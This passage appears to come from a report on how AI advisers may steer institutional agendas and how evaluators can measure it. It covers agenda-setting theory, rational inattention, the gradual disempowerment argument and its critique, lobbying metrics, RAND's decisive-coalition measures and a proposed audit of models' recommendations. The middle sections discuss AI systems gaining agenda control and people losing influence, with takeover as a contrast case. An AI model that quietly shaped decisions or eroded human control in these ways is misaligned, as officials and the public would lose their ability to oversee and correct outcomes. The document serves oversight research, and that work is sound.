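All three voters prefer z to w, yet they end up with w after three rounds of voting. In the last round, the setter will propose their own favourite among the policies that can beat the one in force, so y would replace z, x would replace y, and w would replace x. In the first round, the setter proposes y. If it passes, the two remaining rounds lead to x and then w. If it fails, they lead from z to y and then x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes in the first round and again in both later rounds. All three voters would be better off if they could agree to reject every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement in the last round because they prefer y to z.

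Ali and colleagues proved a general version of this. With enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, if and only if the choice is "manipulable". A choice is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. (When policies vary continuously, the setter can get as close to the favourite as they like.) The result has several conditions:

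- One person makes all the proposals and can adapt each one to the last vote.
- The process has a known end. With a finite list of policies, the number of rounds must be at least one less than the number of policies.
- The participants know one another's preferences and anticipate later rounds.

Choices with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable when people judge policies by their distance from an ideal, but a choice along one dimension usually is not. In the bus budget, extra rounds would not help the setter, because no figure above 70 could beat 70. But a setter can make a choice manipulable by bundling it with other issues or with side payments. Once side payments are possible, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule. An integrated plan for transport, housing and parks may be sensible policy, but it also gives its drafter more room to steer the outcome than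 three separate plans would.

Few councils give one person sole control over proposals, so the theorem describes an extreme case. An AI adviser would have this power only if officials passed its drafts on unchanged and let it respond to every vote. A more likely danger is that a committee chair uses AI to work out the next proposal overnight, which used to take too much work to be practical. Each draft could be accurate and win a majority, so an evaluator who scored the drafts one at a time would miss the change of direction. Researchers at RAND have proposed measures based on decisive coalitions, which are groups, such as the majority here, that can settle a choice whatever the others want.

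### When the reader stops looking

Unlike the voters in these theories, who already know all they need to, real officials have to find things out, and advice affects how hard they look. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) studied this in *Does AI Help or Harm?* using the theory of rational inattention, which assumes that attention takes effort and that people investigate only as far as seems worthwhile.

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. The patient is at low risk with probability 0.3, has a condition that makes treatment harmful with probability 0.6, and is severely ill with probability 0.1. Treatment is worth 1 in the low-risk case, −3 in the harmful case and 3 in the severe case, while doing nothing is worth 0. The doctor can order tests before deciding, but more informative tests cost more.

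Without AI, the doctor does some testing and makes decisions worth 0.364 on average, before testing costs. The numbers imply that the doctor treats about 86% of the severe cases and 44% of the low-risk ones, and very rarely treats anyone the treatment would harm.

Now the doctor has an AI that identifies severely ill patients with perfect accuracy, and treats all of them. Among the remaining patients, one in three would still gain a little from treatment and the other two would be harmed. The possible gain is too small to justify more tests, so the doctor stops investigating and treats none of them. The average value of the decisions is 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, about 17.6% lower than without the AI.

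The doctor has not made a mistake, because the net result after subtracting the cost of testing rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The tests had cost 0.244 and now cost nothing. In an institution, one person often saves the effort while others live with the decision. An official who spends two fewer hours on a briefing gains those hours, but what the official did not find may harm tenants.

Chen and colleagues also proved that this loss cannot occur when the world has only two possible states, such as severely ill or not. If the theory holds, researchers who tested AI advice on a question with two possible answers would not find the problem, even if they watched real people use the advice. Strategic questions usually have many more possible answers.

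Advice can cause a different kind of loss when there are four categories, three with high stakes and one routine. If it makes the routine category seem more likely, it can draw attention away from the other three. In Chen and colleagues' example, this lowers the value of decisions by about 0.6%, so the effect can be small. They also show that where advice can do harm, making it more informative can worsen decisions before improving them.

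These mathematical results concern perfectly rational people and do not show how often officials behave this way. But they do suggest something to measure, and Chen and colleagues recommend that auditors record follow-up tests, searches and checks of the evidence as well as final decisions. In the invented city, an auditor would check whether the chief of staff still opens the folder of complaints after reading the memo. Someone who used to read a hundred complaints each January might have noticed that the word "mould" kept coming up.

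### When this year's plan becomes next year's evidence

A plan also affects what an institution knows a year later. After the council makes late buses a priority, the transport department starts publishing monthly figures on delays, but nobody counts mouldy flats. The following January, the chief of staff gives the AI the old plan and the new reports, which contain far better evidence about buses than about mould. If the AI puts buses at the top again, that ranking now accurately reflects the documents.

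A simple invented calculation shows how such effects can accumulate. Suppose that each year's draft shifts $2 million from housing to transport, compared with what the human analyst would have proposed from the same documents. Suppose also that 80% of the previous year's total shift carries over, because the old plan affects the new budget and reports. If Dₜ is the total shift in year t, b the new shift each year and r the share that carries over, then

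Dₜ = b + rDₜ₋₁

With b = 2 and r = 0.8, the shift is $2 million in the first year and about $6.7 million in the fifth, then approaches $10 million. If the council started from fresh evidence every January, r would be 0 and the shift would stay at $2 million. An evaluator who tested one draft would learn only b. The value of r depends on how the institution uses its own documents, so nobody could find it by testing the AI alone.

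Budget rules can have a similar effect even without new drafts. Making last year's spending the fallback, as Oregon did after 1987, protects voters from the threat of a very low fallback, but it can also preserve an earlier excess. If last year's bus budget was $70 million, that becomes the fallback. The median councillor still wants $50 million, but the council can vote only on the official's draft, which will never offer that figure, so spending stays at $70 million.

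People outside an institution can also contribute to this cycle. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes government as a loop in which institutions take in demands from the public, process them, and return decisions that the public can contest. It argues that AI can weaken this loop even if every model does what its users want and breaks no rule. For example, one person could use AI to send an agency thousands of plausible comments on a proposed regulation. The agency might respond by restricting who can comment, or by using AI to sort the comments, in which case the sorting system would help decide whose concerns officials hear. This is a position paper and does not measure how often this happens, but it identifies a harm that testers could not find by reading the comments one by one.

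*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the idea much further in a speculative account where AI systems draw governments' attention towards visible crises, and analysts who could foresee slower problems leave or move to emergency work. The government then has fewer people able to question the AI. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These timescales follow from the assumptions in the equations and should not count as forecasts. The loss of expert staff is easier to take seriously because a ministry could check how many of its analysts still work on long-term problems.

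### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from single institutions to whole societies. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being necessary to them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot neglect them completely.

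Kulveit and colleagues argue that both kinds of influence will weaken if AI takes over most of this work. They compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to respond to their citizens. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Problems in one area would spread to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to change laws. People might eventually lose, perhaps permanently, the power to influence what happens to them or even to secure what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe that could happen without any AI trying to seize control.

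As one step in their argument, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may come to rely more on AI when they choose which laws to make, draft them and check what existing law requires. Elections would continue, but citizens and even politicians would have less effect on the main decisions. This would be strategic influence on a very large scale, although the full argument also requires AI to replace most human labour.

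*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique its author calls very rough, accepts several of these points but not the conclusion. It mainly objects that convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding most of the power. People who own capital would still receive income after wages disappeared, and they could have AI invest it for them. Only dozens of people formally control the leading states and AI companies, and the author doubts they would let themselves lose control if truthful AI assistants warned them it was happening. The author guesses that all humans being disempowered despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

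This is a good objection to the claim about all of humanity, but it does much less to reassure ordinary citizens, because the author agrees that most people could lose power while an elite keeps it. The objection also depends on those with formal control keeping real control. Britain's government still acts in the king's name, but the king no longer decides its policies. The comparison is limited because British kings lost much of their power visibly, through war and revolution.

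The critique also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since well-aligned AI might be more competent and less selfish than the people it replaced, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake. Much depends on whose aims the AI serves. An adviser that faithfully serves a ministry may still serve the public badly, as a loyal human official may.

Another objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but this is true only if someone is measuring the problem. An AI takeover or a coup might become obvious too late to stop, whereas people could study a slow loss of influence as it developed and use AI to help correct it. Without measurement, the mould in the invented city could stay off the agenda for ten years without anyone at the council knowing there was something to correct.

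Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that states, markets and culture keep one another in check. They answer that influence between these systems can harm people as easily as protect them, and cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence laws and public attitudes. They also warn that a system relied on to restrain another may become overburdened. The tobacco example shows that checks can fail for a long time, but not that they fail in general, and smoking laws did eventually change.

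### How institutions correct themselves

Institutions have dealt with biased and forgetful advisers for centuries, and some of their defences would also work against AI. But each defence blocks only some of these mechanisms, so an institution's protection depends on which defences it has.

Letting members amend proposals directly counters the power of whoever writes the only draft. In the bus budget example, it removes the distortion entirely. It cannot remove a voting cycle, because the three committee members could keep replacing one remedy with another until someone closed the debate, and the timing would then decide the winner. Romer and Rosenthal saw an advantage in controlled agendas for this reason, because they always produce a decision. If a setter exploits cycles, it helps to put the status quo in the final vote or to let members reopen the question later. Ali and colleagues note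 that in related theories, unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the setter, while a fixed deadline restores the setter's power. A council that must settle everything by 31 December is therefore more exposed to such a setter than one that can return to the subject in February.

Rival advisers help when advice omits options and when readers stop searching for themselves. In the medical example, if another adviser could identify the low-risk patients, the doctor would treat everyone who could benefit and no one else. The decisions would then be worth 0.6, twice what they are worth with the AI's advice alone. In the invented city, a tenants' association could act as the rival by bringing the council its own count of mouldy flats. The rival has to know something different. If the chief of staff checks one AI memo by asking the same AI for another, both may leave out the mould, and several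 institutions that use the same model could share the error.

Elections can interrupt feedback, because new councillors may throw out the old plan and demand different information. Elections can also change who controls the agenda or what the median councillor wants. But they come years apart, and voters judge mainly what they can see. Voters can punish a council for late buses much more easily than for never considering higher pay for drivers. New councillors may also get their first briefing from the same staff, who use the same AI and last year's documents.

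Markets give firms evidence that their own planners did not write. A clothing company whose AI-drafted plan favours the wrong products will have unsold stock within months, and less of that plan should carry over into the next. This works best for errors that soon cost money, and less well if competitors make the same error or if a neglected project would have taken ten years to show a benefit.

Competition between AI developers might also produce more varied advice, since a model that always suggests the same ideas is of little use for research. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this but think the competitive pressure is weak in government communications, legal work and regulated industries, where customers often prefer consistent and cautious language. A ministry that buys AI for its consistency will probably need to get dissenting advice from other sources.

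## Choosing the decision, the comparison and the measure

An evaluator who wants to know whether AI is changing an institution's direction has to choose which decision to study, what to compare the AI with, and what to count. Each choice affects the answer, so evaluators should write all three down before collecting any data. That way, they cannot later pick the version with the most striking result.

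### A recurring decision with records

The best decision to study is one that the institution makes repeatedly in the same form, such as an annual plan or budget. A budget can be compared with last year's, has a fixed deadline and usually leaves a record of drafts, minutes and final figures. A one-off decision, such as a city's merger of two hospitals, has no earlier version to compare it with. Firms also make repeated decisions, such as the yearly choice of which products to develop. An annual decision gives only five observations in five years, while a committee that meets every month gives sixty, though each meeting matters less.

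Local councils often keep good enough records to compare their agendas before and after they adopt an AI model. Aarhus University's *data and codebooks* on Danish local politics cover more than 250,000 agenda items from the councils of all 98 municipalities, mainly from 2007 to 2016. The researchers sorted the items into 25 major topics and 189 subtopics, so anyone can work out how much of a council's agenda went to elder care or park maintenance in a given year. An evaluator could use the same method for the comparison.

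The real decision may not appear on a formal agenda. *Why Digitalization is NOT on the Local Political Agenda* (2023) found that digitalisation was almost absent from Danish council agendas, although it was central to how local government was developing. Important priorities therefore came from outside the elected councils. Anyone studying AI's effect on digital policy there would need the decision-makers' records, such as the chief executive's plans.

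The records also have to cover what happened before a proposal reached the formal agenda. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, imagines a European directive that passes with hardly any lobbying. An observer might conclude that interest groups had no effect, even though they had shaped the text before the European Commission approved it. Dür adds that a study based on a database of Commission proposals leaves out every initiative that lobbyists blocked at an earlier stage. In the invented city, an evaluator who started from the council's agenda would miss the 240 complaints about mould that never reached the council, so the study has to start from the complaints and the departments' reports.

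### What to compare the AI with

Dahl's subtraction requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and "otherwise" can mean several things. Suppose that the invented council takes up mould with probability 0.1 when the AI model writes the January memo. The model's influence M then depends on the alternative:

| Alternative to the model's memo | Probability that the council takes up mould | M | Question answered |
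|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's memo | 0.50 | −0.40 | Should the city replace the analyst with this model? |
| Another model's memo | 0.15 | −0.05 | Does it matter which model the city buys? |
| No memo | 0.05 | +0.05 | Does the model help a city that has nobody to write a memo? |

The memo is the same in every row, but its influence is strongly negative, slightly negative or slightly positive.

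A comparison with another model is the easiest to make, because an evaluator can give both models the same documents, but it is also the easiest to misread. In this example, the difference is only 0.05 because both models overlook complaints scattered across three departments. Replacing the analyst with either model would push mould off the agenda, yet a reader could take the small difference to mean that neither model affects the council much.

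Comparing AI with a human adviser is usually fairest, but the evaluator has to specify the adviser's working conditions, since an analyst with a week to read 3,000 complaints will write a different memo from one with an afternoon. Many analysts also use AI. If the one in the comparison does, the study measures the effect of removing human judgment and cannot show what AI adds.

"No AI" is the vaguest comparison, though it sounds like the simplest. In one city an analyst would write the memo instead, while in another that post no longer exists and councillors would have to read the reports themselves. Switching the AI off also differs from never having had it. In the earlier invented calculation, where most of each year's shift from housing to transport carried over, the total shift reaches about $7.4 million by the sixth year. If the city stopped using AI that January, about $5.4 million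 of the shift would remain, because staff would still have last year's plan to work from. A test that compared the sixth year's budget with and without AI would therefore detect only the $2 million added that year.

Research on lobbying suggests that including a counterfactual matters more than refining it. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that interest groups' measured success in the European Union changed when researchers considered the reversion point, which is what would happen without a new decision. Different ways of including that point gave largely similar findings. The three comparisons in the table are still not interchangeable, because each is used to answer a different question.

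### Counting proposals and framings

Evaluators have no standard set of measures for AI's influence on institutions. The four proposed here follow the places where an adviser can influence a decision. For the agenda, an evaluator can calculate the share of items that AI proposed first:

A = items that AI proposed first ÷ all items on the agenda

If 5 of 20 items were first recorded in an AI's output, A is 25%. An item that the user mentioned in the prompt should not count as the AI's. The earliest record may not be the true origin, since a councillor could have raised the matter over lunch. The measure also leaves out everything that AI removes. A memo that drops the subject of mould and adds no new ones scores zero, so the evaluator should also list the matters in the source documents that are missing from the agenda.

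For the option set, the evaluator can calculate a survival rate:

S = AI-proposed options that reach the final list ÷ all AI-proposed options

Suppose an AI proposes 40 options and the staff propose 12, and officials keep 10 of the AI's and 6 of the staff's. The AI then supplied 10 of the 16 options on the final list, because it proposed so many. The survival rates, 25% for the AI and 50% for the staff, suggest that officials prefer their colleagues' ideas, but they don't show how much of the list came from the AI. Evaluators should therefore report the number of proposals alongside the survival rate.

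For problem framing, the useful cases are those where the AI and the staff disagree:

F = matters where the final text uses the AI's framing ÷ matters where the AI's framing differed from the staff's

Suppose a plan covers 20 matters. The AI and the staff frame 12 of them in the same way, and the final text keeps those framings. They differ on the other 8, and the text follows the AI on 6 of those. F is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Counting all 20 matters would give 90%, mostly because of framings the staff would have chosen anyway.

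This requires staff to write down their own view of each problem before they read the AI's. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) reports that Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, also sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. But if writing first makes people more independent, the study will underestimate AI's influence in offices where nobody does this.

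High scores on these measures do not prove influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates this with Zelig, a man who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest to him. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always win. In voting theory he is a dictator, because the committee prefers whatever he strictly prefers, even though he is only following someone else. Similarly, if an AI guesses what the chief of staff wants and proposes that, it could have a survival rate of 100% and make no difference to the council's decisions.

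### Measuring shifts in attention and money

The fourth measure avoids the question of who proposed what. It uses the share of attention or money that each topic receives, and compares the shares before and after the institution starts using AI. Here are the agenda shares of an invented council:

| Topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Roads | 25% | 25% | 0 |
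| Schools | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Parks | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Buses | 10% | 20% | +10 |

A common summary of such a change is the total variation distance. If pₖ is the share of topic k before and qₖ its share after, then

distance = ½ Σ |qₖ − pₖ| = ½ (10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 10) = 10 percentage points

The sum is halved because every point one topic gains is lost by another. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) explains that the distance is also an upper limit, so no topic or group of topics can have gained or lost more than 10 points here. But a small distance can hide a change concentrated in one category, so the study also reports the largest single difference and where it occurs. If mould had been 2% of the agenda and buses had taken its entire share, the distance would be only 2 points.

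Chance makes the distance look larger than it should. Two samples from the same population almost never match exactly, and because a distance is never below zero, these chance differences can only add to it. Signed differences can cancel out because some are positive and others negative. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) describes the problem for the earth mover's distance, a related measure that also accounts for how far apart the categories are.

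The effect can be as large as the change in the invented council. Suppose that its priorities never change, and that each of its n agenda items in a year falls into one of the five topics at random, with the probabilities in the "before" column. The average distance between two such years is approximately

Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) ÷ √(πn)

With 100 items a year this is about 11 points, slightly more than the 10 points in the table. With 1,000 items it is about 3.5 points. The Danish data contain roughly 250 items per council per year, which would give about 7 points with these five topics.

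Segregation researchers have the same difficulty with their dissimilarity index, which measures how unevenly two groups are spread across schools or neighbourhoods. Mazza and Punzo (2015), in *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections*, proved that the index's bias is never negative under random allocation. Allen, Burgess and colleagues, in *More Reliable Inference for the Dissimilarity Index of Segregation*, warn that the index can be large even without systematic segregation when the schools or neighbourhoods are small.

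Hung's remedy is to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. For the invented council, the evaluator would pool the 200 items from both years, deal them at random into two piles of 100, calculate the distance between the piles, and repeat this thousands of times. The change is probably real if most of the shuffled distances are below 10 points, but if many are above it, the data do not show a change. Bootstrapping, which is more common and resamples each year separately, does not solve the problem because it starts from data that already contain the chance differences. Shuffling can still understate the role of chance because it treats agenda items as independent, when one planning dispute can produce five of them.

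Even a real change may have nothing to do with AI. A signed measure against comparison councils deals better with both problems. Before looking at the agendas, the evaluator lists the topics that the model tends to favour, using tests of the model itself. Suppose that the only topic on the list is buses. Their share rose by 10 points in the invented council and by 4 points, on average, in similar councils that did not use the model. The net shift is

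(+10) − (+4) = +6 points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that all the councils faced, such as a rise in fuel prices. It assumes that the invented council would otherwise have changed as much as the others did. Chance can still raise or lower the result, but it does each equally often. Among 50 councils with 100 items a year and unchanged priorities, the average distance would be about 11 points, while the average signed change would be close to zero.

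The 6 points would be weak evidence if they came from one small council. With 100 items a year, the 10-point rise has a standard error of about 5 points, so an evaluator would need more items or more councils. A signed measure can also miss unexpected changes. If the model also drew attention to parks, and parks were not on the list, the change would show only in the distance, so both measures are worth calculating.

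Shares can also mislead when the agenda grows. Mortensen and Seeberg (2015), in *Why Are Some Policy Agendas Larger than Others?*, argue from the Danish data that agendas are limited but not fixed, so councils sometimes deal with more problems by discussing more items. If the invented agenda grew by half, housing could keep all its items and still fall from 30% to 20%. Evaluators should report the number of items beside the shares. For money, they should report the amounts and separate spending the law requires from spending the council can choose.

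### How political scientists measure lobbying

Lobbyists also supply officials with proposals, arguments and drafts, and political scientists have tried for decades to measure lobbyists' influence. They mainly use three methods, each of which tends to go wrong in a different way.

In process tracing, researchers use documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps from a group's efforts to the final decision. Dür cites a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles that credited the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, with helping to get the Single European Act passed. Cowles relied on the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing of its activities. The method tends to underestimate influence, because researchers who find no record of one step may conclude that there was no influence. AI could make tracing easier, since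 office software may keep prompts and drafts, but researchers would still miss a minister's conversation with a chatbot on a private phone, just as they miss a lobbyist's private dinner.

Reputation surveys ask participants or experts who is influential. They are fairly simple and can cover every channel, including private ones, but they measure only perceived influence. Dür reports that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that the other has more influence on European trade policy. Surveys about AI could be distorted in similar ways, with some officials playing down their use of it to appear independent and others exaggerating it to justify the cost. Officials also could not report the influence of something the AI left out if they had not noticed the omission.

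The third method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with what it got. It works even if all the lobbying was secret, and researchers can apply it to many decisions. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) collected the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on 70 European legislative acts and concluded that business was, overall, less successful than citizen groups. But a group can get what it wanted because of somebody else's efforts, so Dür expects the method to overestimate influence. It can also miss influence, as when a group loses but prevents an even worse result.

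Methods that score how close an actor's position is to the outcome also put actors with extreme positions at a disadvantage. Suppose the invented council would have spent $30 million on buses without advice. Its AI model recommends $70 million and its analyst recommends $50 million. The council ignores the analyst, but the model's memo persuades it to spend $50 million. The analyst gets a perfect score despite having no influence, while the model, which caused the whole increase, scores worse because its recommendation was $20 million from the outcome. The survival rate of AI-proposed options has the same weakness, because it records which options succeed but not why.

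The three kinds of measure can give different results for the same organisations. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, surveyed 312 organisations involved in Swiss energy policy. They asked each one to rate its own influence on a six-point scale and to name others it considered influential. They measured preference attainment by comparing organisations' answers in public consultations with what parliament decided on 44 specific questions. Parliament's decision matched the organisation's preference in 61% of cases, yet more than half of the organisations were not named as influential by anyone.

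Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others named them more often, but they were slightly less likely to get what they wanted. That last result was less robust, losing statistical significance when the researchers replaced the political budget with the number of political staff or the organisation's total budget. Still, a study that used only one measure of influence could have concluded either that money buys influence or that it does not, depending on the measure.

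Dür recommends combining methods, especially process tracing and preference attainment, because their errors tend to run in opposite directions. For AI, an evaluator could calculate the survival rate of the AI's options, then trace a random sample of them through the drafts to see whether staff had already thought of them. Dür offers no general rule for deciding which method to trust when the two disagree. AI is easier to study than a lobbyist in one respect, because a lobbyist may hide what they want, whereas an evaluator can give a model the same documents a hundred times and see what it recommends.

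### RAND's coalition measures

Proposals and outcomes show little about who has the power to decide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), examines that power using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The report's central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice by itself. *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* traces this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that would no longer be decisive if any member left.

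Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency, meaning people's collective capacity to shape outcomes:

- human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions;
- AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own;
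- AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that people see.

An invented example shows how the metrics work. Ahmed, Brown and Costa decide the city's bus policy by majority vote, so any two of them are enough. The table shows what happens under three different changes:

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Size | Coalitions that include the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people vote | Ahmed and Brown; Ahmed and Costa; Brown and Costa | 2 | 0 of 3 |
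| Costa decides alone | Costa | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| An AI takes Brown's seat | Ahmed and Costa; Ahmed and the AI; Costa and the AI | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| An AI writes the list of options and three people vote | Ahmed and Brown; Ahmed and Costa; Brown and Costa | 2 | 0 of 3 |

When the AI takes Brown's seat, the minimal coalitions change in composition but not in number or size. If the AI writes the list of options instead, the table stays the same, because any two people can still choose from that list. The invented city is an example of the second case, since the memo there left out higher pay for drivers.

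To include agenda control, an evaluator has to start before the list of options exists and ask which groups could get higher pay adopted from there. If only the AI can add options, each minimal coalition for higher pay consists of the AI and two people, so its size rises from 2 to 3. If members can propose their own options, any two people are decisive again under the formal rules. The metrics therefore depend on whether the evaluator uses the formal rules or actual practice, since the right to add options may mean little if nobody has used it in three years.

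Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Evaluators can use this state as a fixed point for measuring how far an institution has moved, but reaching it does not by itself show that AI is in charge. If Costa decided everything alone, the city would meet the definition without using any AI, so evaluators need to check who or what is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are.

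Moon and Boudreaux say that existing evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment but leave out structural effects on human decision-making. They call for "agency evaluations", with benchmarks for when AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the available alternatives. They also want institutions to track who is in these coalitions over time, because individual changes may not look catastrophic, and they suggest participation thresholds and tests of reversibility. In June 2026 Boudreaux said that he and his colleagues were developing "agency audits" for governments, companies and researchers to use when new models come out.

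*Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for their potential to disempower the user. On one of its scales, the potential is mild if the user asks for input but keeps authority, and severe if the user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life. These ratings are useful for protecting individuals but are a poor measure of AI's influence on institutions. If a chief of staff asks for a memo, edits it and signs it, the conversation would probably get a low rating, even if the memo determined what the council discussed all year.

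Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over. An institution could begin recording these now, but the override rate is hard to interpret. If officials reject 2% of recommendations, the advice may be excellent or they may have stopped checking it. Decision times could help distinguish the two, since officials who approve forty-page plans within two minutes are probably not checking them. Neither figure would reveal the missing mould, because the councillors had no recommendation about it to override.

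## Testing which priorities and options a model proposes

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model's likely influence before the model is released by asking it for the kind of advice that officials and managers want and counting what it proposes. This audit is the cheapest test of strategic influence because nobody has to make decisions with the model's help. It measures which problems the model tends to raise, how it frames them, which options it lists and how it ranks them. Existing studies have carried out several of the steps below, but the combined procedure is a proposal.

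### The audit step by step

The evaluator starts by collecting requests that people in the job actually make, such as "Here are this year's reports. What should we put first?" The requests should be open-ended. Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but whoever writes the choices has already set the agenda and the options, so the evaluator can measure only how the model ranks them.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested how much a fixed list of options leaves out. Their models chose among set responses to nuclear crises and negotiations, and the researchers reran a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models picked it in 40 of 136 responses, including 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original choices were to cooperate or not. At least one of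 two human coders matched 28 of the 40 proposals to the same model's usual earlier answer. The fixed choices therefore mostly captured the direction of the advice but omitted the conditions, which can be most of the policy in a negotiation.

The evaluator then sends each request many times, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. In the nuclear benchmark, eight models answered every question five times, and a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalating a crisis. On 24% of those questions, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Fifty runs per request give a much better but still rough estimate. A matter missing from all 50 answers might still appear in up to about 7% of the model's answers.

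Between runs, the evaluator changes details that should not matter, such as the wording and the order of the documents, and details that might, such as the country or the party in power. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) found that swapping the order of two business strategies made ChatGPT 19% less likely to give its usual answer. The evaluator can separate the effects of these details by using every combination equally often.

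Next, two people independently code the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They record the problems, causes, options and rankings in each one, following written rules. The rules can shape the result, as Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle found when they analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes the results:

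- Five experts read the documents closely and noticed assumptions that the texts left implicit.
- A statistical model that groups words occurring together produced 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them.
- A custom version of GPT-4 produced 713 labels, each with a quotation, and the researchers built 12 themes from them.
- A script that sent each document to a GPT model separately produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine.

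All four methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security. But the final list of themes depended on merging rules that the researchers wrote themselves. In the invented city, a coder who merged "mould" into "housing" could report that the model never omits housing.

To record what the model leaves off the agenda, the evaluator needs a list of every matter in the source documents that could reasonably be on it, such as any with more than 100 complaints. People should write this list before they see the model's answers, because otherwise they may overlook the same matters the model did.

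Finally, the evaluator gives the same documents and requests to other models and to a panel of practitioners. Jensen and colleagues had no such panel but recommend one for future work. They cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### An invented audit of the council memo

Suppose an evaluator tests two models for the invented city. Each model gets the departments' reports and the 3,000 complaints, and must name the five matters the council should put first. The evaluator varies whether the reports or the complaints come first, and whether the request describes the mayor as centre-left or centre-right. Running each of the four versions 25 times gives 100 answers per model. Twenty officials from similar cities each write one memo from the same documents.

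| What the answer contains | Model A (100 answers) | Model B (100 answers) | Officials (20 memos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late buses on the list | 97 | 94 | 18 (90%) |
| Mould on the list | 8 | 14 | 10 (50%) |
| Staff shortage as a cause of late buses | 11 | 15 | 9 (45%) |
| Higher pay for drivers as a remedy | 9 | 12 | 8 (40%) |

Chance could explain the small differences between the two models. Their difference from the officials is much larger, and an audit that compared only the models would have missed it. Allowing for chance, model A would list mould in roughly 4% to 15% of answers, and officials like these would list it in 30% to 70% of memos.

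Comparing the four versions can show whether the order of the files and the mayor's politics affect the advice. Suppose that all eight of model A's answers that include mould came from the 50 runs in which the complaints were first. The city could then improve the advice by putting the complaints first, although mould would still appear in only 16% of those answers. Suppose also that model A ranks the bus lane first in 34 of the 50 answers for a centre-left mayor and 15 of the 50 for a centre-right one. Measuring this difference would not settle whether it is acceptable. Some councillors would call it adapting to the voters' choice, while others would call it guessing what the mayor wants to hear.

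These 100 answers all concern one city's documents, so more runs on the same files would not show whether model A generally overlooks complaints scattered across departments. The evaluator would need documents from many cities. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues averaged their results by scenario, so that a scenario with many versions did not count for more than one with few.

### What models notice in policy documents

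Officials often ask a model what a document is about before they ask it what to do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models on this task, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The models all received the same prompt, which imitated a policy analyst's request, and scored AI policies from 0 to 100 on 31 items under five headings: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The main set contained 91 policies, mostly American, and the researchers used another 883 documents as a check.

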